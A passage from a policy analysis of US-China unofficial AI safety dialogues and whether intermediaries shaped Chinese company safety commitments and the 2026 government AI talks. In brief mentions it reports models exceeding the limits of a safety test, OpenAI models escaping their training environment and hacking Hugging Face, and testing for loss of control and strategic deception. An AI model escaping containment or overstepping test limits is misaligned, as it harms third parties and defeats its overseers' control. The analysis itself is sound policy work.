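Intermediaries cannot remove these risks, but they can give Chinese participants a good answer if a security officer asks why they met foreigners. The best answer is that a recognised Chinese institution invited them. Foreign nonprofits without a registered office in China need a Chinese partner for temporary activities anyway, and the partner normally has to notify the police at least 15 days in advance. The partner must be a state body, a public institution or a registered social organisation, so an ordinary company does not qualify. Exchanges between universities or scientific institutes follow separate rules, which may make them easier to arrange.

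The same partner makes the meeting look to an American critic like the Chinese state's event. The partner may also influence who attends. An organiser can partly address these concerns by publishing which institution chose each participant and making sure the Chinese partner did not choose the whole Chinese side. But the organiser cannot protect itself from later sanctions on the partner, as happened to IDAIS with the Beijing Academy.

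Approved venues offer similar protection. A Chinese scientist can defend attending the World AI Conference, which the premier has opened, or a meeting held by CnAISDA. But foreigners at these events see what their hosts have prepared. McCallum and Featherston argue that congressional visits are worthwhile only if they get beyond "a curated itinerary of showcase development", and the same applies to visits by safety researchers. Meeting in Singapore avoids this problem, but a Chinese specialist who needs permission to travel may be unable to attend.

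Chinese participants can also use the leadership's vocabulary. A researcher can cite Xi's call for human control of AI to present work on loss of control as a response to national policy, although many Chinese officials consider that danger remote. Western readers may find such language harder to trust, particularly when an intermediary repeats a slogan about global governance without explaining it. They might also wonder whether the intermediary agrees with the other half of Xi's message, about overstretching national security. Intermediaries would be clearer if they attributed the official phrase to Xi and then described plainly what the researchers tested.

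A technical agenda is easier to defend in Beijing than a debate about slowing AI down. A workshop on measuring deception in models need not take a position on chips, Taiwan or surveillance. Western critics can object that it avoids the subjects on which they most distrust China. A technical workshop is also more likely than a political discussion to run into American export controls. Organisers can avoid this by using only published research, but participants then learn less that is new.

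The last common precaution is to publish what people said without their names, as Concordia did after its December 2024 meeting on safety testing. This shields Chinese speakers from the public, but Western readers cannot tell which views were theirs. A summary would be much more informative if it reported that most of the Chinese participants shared a view, but if only three of them attended, that would come close to naming them.

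## What changed, and how much of it the intermediaries caused

Foundations pay for these meetings, and researchers take risks to attend them, hoping that something will change. The possible results range from contact, which is fairly easy to arrange, to restraint that requires a company or government to give up something it wants.

| Level of result | What it means | Good evidence that an intermediary caused it |
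|---|---|---|
| Contact | People from both countries meet or exchange information | A record of who invited them |
| Agreed text | They sign the same statement | A named organiser, or drafts |
| Changed company practice | A developer starts to test, disclose or restrict something | The intermediary's name on the document, or a company's account of where it got the idea |
| Changed government policy | A government adopts a rule or position, or opens official talks | An official's testimony, or unusual wording that an intermediary used first |
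| Restraint when it is costly | A company or government gives up something valuable, such as an early release, because of the danger | Testimony that an intermediary's assurances about the other side affected the decision |

Timing is the simplest clue, but it is more useful for ruling out an intermediary's influence than for proving it. For example, Zhou Bowen proposed the yellow lines before the Venice meeting, so the meeting could not have been their source. Copied wording is strong evidence only if the phrase is unusual. The names of participants show that an idea could have reached a company or ministry through them, but not that it did. Officials' testimony is the most direct evidence, although officials like to credit themselves, and a Chinese official may not want to admit that an idea came from abroad.

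A claim of influence also needs a plausible account of what would have happened without the intermediary. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* traces how four Western essays on advanced AI spread in China through ordinary media. Discussions of one, "AI 2027", drew nearly 200,000 views on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, and discussions of another, "The Adolescence of Technology", drew nearly 280,000. Many Chinese readers would therefore have come across the general warnings anyway. An intermediary is more likely to make a difference by providing something they could not easily find, such as a working test or an introduction to a regulator.

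Intermediaries organised the meetings, so they clearly caused much of the contact and the agreed texts. Concordia counted eight unofficial dialogues on AI between China and the West in its 2024 report and now counts 12, according to ChinaTalk. How much intermediaries caused at the higher levels is harder to judge.

### The companies' commitments of 2024 and 2025

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which works closely with the industry ministry's think tank, organised the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. They promised, among other things, to set up safety teams, test their models and be more open about them.

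The text closely resembles the Seoul commitments, which suggests an intergovernmental source. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original Seoul signatories, according to SCSP. Concordia could have influenced the text through its post on the alliance's safety committee, but holding the post is not evidence that it drafted anything. The Seoul text was public, so the alliance could have copied it without help.

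CnAISDA's July 2025 version, which DeepSeek did not sign, put slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and preventing the most severe risks. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the alliance also persuaded 13 companies to sign separate commitments on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

AI Frontiers found in autumn 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. The domestic promises are hard for outsiders to check. In July 2025, for example, the ministry's think tank tested 15 models from three companies, but ChinAI notes that it reported most of the results without naming the models.

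China Economic Review (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result for that particular model, and only nine had one by launch day. The companies may have tested others privately. The count also covers several years before the commitments existed, so it shows how rare disclosure has been but not whether the commitments improved it.

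Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment offered one explanation in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, recorded before the May 2026 summit. He said Chinese developers do less voluntary testing for extreme risks because they already have to satisfy many compulsory rules, whereas American developers have faced fewer rules and put more effort into voluntary tests.

### Research and company practice in 2026

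Concordia AI published a new edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* on 14 July 2026. According to EconoTimes, it counted 57 Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced AI in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. The report also identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, and found that Shanghai AI Laboratory had co-written about one paper in ten. The 2024 edition had counted nearly 15 papers a month and 11 key groups.

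Chinese AI safety research has almost certainly grown, but the rate is less certain because the newer figures are for single months, whereas the 2024 figure is a six-month average. The total also depends on which papers Concordia considers relevant, and Concordia benefits when foreigners think the field is important. If Chinese AI research as a whole grew as fast, safety's share of it did not rise.

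More papers do not mean that companies have become more careful. Concordia found that five of ten leading developers had released some safety results in the past year, which sounds much better than SemiAnalysis's 3.6%. Both figures can be right, because Concordia counts a developer that published one result even if it released 50 models.

Several companies changed their practice that autumn. On 4 November Tencent (2026) promised to publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks, for its new Hy4 model. The card ran to 81 pages and included outside evaluations of extreme risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Moonshot reduced its latest model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and Zhipu reviewed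 the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing it in stages.

Concordia may have contributed to Tencent's change. In 2025 it reported that biological risk was rising steeply in Tencent's Hunyuan models. Chang (2026) reported in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* that Tencent then limited the cybersecurity data it used to train Hy4, partly to prevent harmful biological research. The timing is consistent with Concordia's influence, and Concordia says it advises Chinese developers, but Tencent would have to confirm the connection. Thorbecke does not name Tencent's outside evaluators. If Concordia was one of them, that would be direct evidence of its influence.

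The companies' caution has other explanations too. Thorbecke attributes it to debates abroad and to pressure at home, where officials had announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use. Moonshot had a more specific reason for concern, since its Kimi-K3 was among several models that, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026), had gone beyond the intended limits of a safety test.

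The risk framework that Concordia wrote with Shanghai AI Laboratory is still the clearest case of an intermediary changing practice, because Concordia's name is on it. AI Frontiers reports that Chinese researchers had previously paid little attention to dangers such as strategic deception. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the laboratory's results from testing models for extreme risks resembled his own company's. The laboratory was already interested in red lines, so it might have done something similar alone, but it chose to work with Concordia on the details.

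### Government talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, considers the meeting a failure. He writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift export controls. But Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the meeting with leading to the presidents' nuclear statement that November.

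The officials arrived expecting different conversations, even though Brookings and Tsinghua had been talking for more than four years by then and the Shaikh Group had held its meetings in the same city a year earlier. Intermediaries ought to be good at preventing this kind of mismatch. Either they did not know what the governments wanted, or what they knew did not affect the choice of delegates.

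The governments then held no formal talks on AI risks for two years. Julian Gewirtz, who had worked on China policy in Biden's White House, told ChinaTalk that the new Trump administration did not want such talks and that senior officials mocked AI safety. Xi seemed more willing, telling Trump in late 2025 that the two countries had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

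In May 2026, during Trump's visit to Beijing, the two presidents agreed to start a new dialogue. Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue, following Bessent's meeting with Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York.

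| Meeting | What both governments announced | What only one side reported |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 2026 | Official talks on AI | US: the talks would aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors |
| New York and Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange by or in November; a channel for AI incidents | US: it had proposed notifying each other of AI incidents that affect national security |
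| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No matching text | US: "joint guardrails", and no autonomous AI in major military actions. China: closer communication, and AI "always under human control" |

The September result is the firmest because the two governments published almost the same words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The main difference is that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's name for AI, where the Chinese government wrote "AI". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also confirmed the dialogue and the channel. But neither government's sentence on the channel defines an incident or specifies how quickly one country must tell the other about one.

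A president's account of the other side's position is much weaker evidence. On the morning of his September meeting with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The statements do not strictly contradict each other, but someone who heard only Trump's would have learned little about what Xi wanted to emphasise.

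The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting have the same weakness. Bessent reported that the leaders had agreed to keep AI from acting autonomously in major military actions, but the Chinese statement that Thorbecke quotes mentions only human control in general. A Chinese official could later deny that the leaders made the military promise without contradicting that statement.

### Why the talks resumed

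Alarm at AI's hacking abilities best explains the change in Washington. Gewirtz linked the change directly to Mythos, saying that an administration that had dismissed AI safety started to take it seriously in the month after Anthropic began briefing officials on what the model could do. His account is more believable because he claims no credit for himself or his former colleagues. Sheehan also thought the Americans had put the subject on the May agenda, though he stressed that he had no inside information.

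Unofficial dialogues continued throughout the two-year pause. IDAIS met in Shanghai in July 2025, for example, while Washington still had little interest in official talks. Since the intermediaries were active both before and after the administration changed its mind, their activity alone cannot explain the timing.

The governments arranged the talks through ordinary diplomacy. Sheehan notes that China's vice finance minister, Liao Min, reportedly discussed the dialogue with Bessent before the Beijing summit. Liao's ministry has little direct involvement in AI policy. Most of the Chinese participants in the unofficial dialogues were scientists, policy scholars or former diplomats, so Liao, who helped arrange the talks, was outside the intermediaries' usual circle.

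China's wish for a larger role in setting global rules helps to explain why Beijing agreed to talk. Gewirtz recalled that Biden's officials at first received a "cold shoulder". Beijing later changed its mind, he said, because other countries were looking to the United States and China for leadership and it saw little downside in talking. Carnegie Endowment researchers reached a similar conclusion about why the Chinese government backed CnAISDA.

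There is less evidence for company lobbying as a cause. At the UN Security Council on 23 September, Amodei called for a global alert system and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for fast, shared incident reporting. Bessent's proposal to China was similar, but his meeting with He was earlier that week, so the speeches probably came too late to inspire it. The companies could have made the same case in private beforehand. Anthropic had certainly influenced the government in another way, by building Mythos and briefing officials on it.

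### What the intermediaries supplied

Even if intermediaries did not restart the talks, they may have supplied ideas for them. The closest match between their proposals and what the governments agreed is the incident channel. On 12 May, Xiao Qian, who helps run the Tsinghua side of the Brookings dialogue, publicly proposed "communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents". Four months later the governments agreed to create one. But hotlines between rivals are an old idea, and Washington proposed this one in September, according to the American account. For Xiao's idea to have influenced that proposal, it would have had to reach Bessent, perhaps through the American team at Brookings, and no official has said that it did.

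Similar wording is also weak evidence that the intermediaries had influence. In April the scientists at the IDAIS meeting in London warned about non-state actors, and a month later Bessent said the purpose of the talks was to address the same concern. But American officials have worried about terrorists for decades, and Sheehan noted that Americans quickly turn to that danger when they discuss AI safety. Roytburg observed that Xi's words about human control in September echoed speeches at the Security Council the day before, including one by Yoshua Bengio. However, Xi had already used the phrase in July, and he and Biden had used it in 2024.

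In an essay published just before the May summit, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent foreign policy think tank, cited the *International AI Safety Report* to argue that AI's abilities were advancing rapidly. Concordia's Kwan Yee Ng was one of many contributors to the 2026 edition, so the citation is better evidence for the value of an international scientific report than for Concordia's influence.

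China's policy documents also changed. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that the first version of a national AI safety framework, in 2024, contained very little on extreme risks, while the 2025 version paid more attention to misuse and loss of control. He attributed the change largely to the technology itself, but also to groups in China that had brought these issues to the leadership's attention. People involved told him that loss of control was on the agenda but that the government had not decided its position. Zhou Bowen, whose laboratory worked with Concordia and co-hosted the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai, now leads an official group on AI safety standards. The intermediaries' ideas could therefore reach Chinese standards through him, though he might have held the same views and received the same job without the intermediaries.

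Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, surveyed seven former US officials and six participants in unofficial AI dialogues for his ChinaTalk article, which also gave Concordia's count of dialogues. He asked them to rate 12 possible subjects for official talks. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials thought productive talks were more likely than not on only two subjects, nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The dialogue participants were more hopeful about nearly every subject.

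The survey covered only 13 people, all Kimmel's contacts or their referrals, so it cannot establish how either profession thinks. It does suggest that people who attend unofficial dialogues may overestimate what governments will do, perhaps because they meet the officials and scholars most willing to cooperate. Kimmel also urged governments to seek out these participants' knowledge and take more interest in their dialogues, which suggests that officials were not already relying on them heavily.

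### Talks without a slowdown

Sceptics can point out that neither country has slowed down. SCSP noted after the September summit that Trump still intended to outpace China, and argued that the Chinese experts who worry about extreme risks have far less authority than the ministries responsible for security and industry. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, predicted that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and recommended narrow talks and maximum pressure through export controls.

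Talks can even make restraint less likely if governments use them as a substitute for it. Kimmel acknowledges that both sides may want to look responsible while doing nothing, and that long negotiations can delay binding rules.

The closest examples of restraint that required a sacrifice are decisions that companies made on their own. Moonshot gave up some of its model's hacking ability, and Alibaba kept its most powerful new model closed, though a closed model may also earn more money. Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. None of these accounts mentions an assurance from the other country. There is not yet a clear case of a bargain in which each side held back because it believed the other would do the same.

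Supporters reply that dialogue is worth having even if nobody slows down. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Xiao has warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. The danger is plausible, because according to the German Marshall Fund, OpenAI models broke out of their training environment in July 2026 and hacked another company, Hugging Face. If models from an American company did the same to a Chinese bank, Beijing would need to know within hours whether anyone had ordered the attack.

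Earlier hotlines give some reason for doubt. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a line meant for such crises, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. China had also suspended several dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. A channel is therefore most likely to fail when relations are bad, which is when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

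Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that an agreement between leaders creates "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies that can evaluate models and act on what they learn. Intermediaries could help with some of this work by running exercises with experts from both countries, as Brookings and Tsinghua have done, and by proposing definitions of a reportable incident, but they cannot make a government answer a call. Regular practice calls would give the governments some early evidence of whether the channel works, although they would not guarantee an answer in a crisis.
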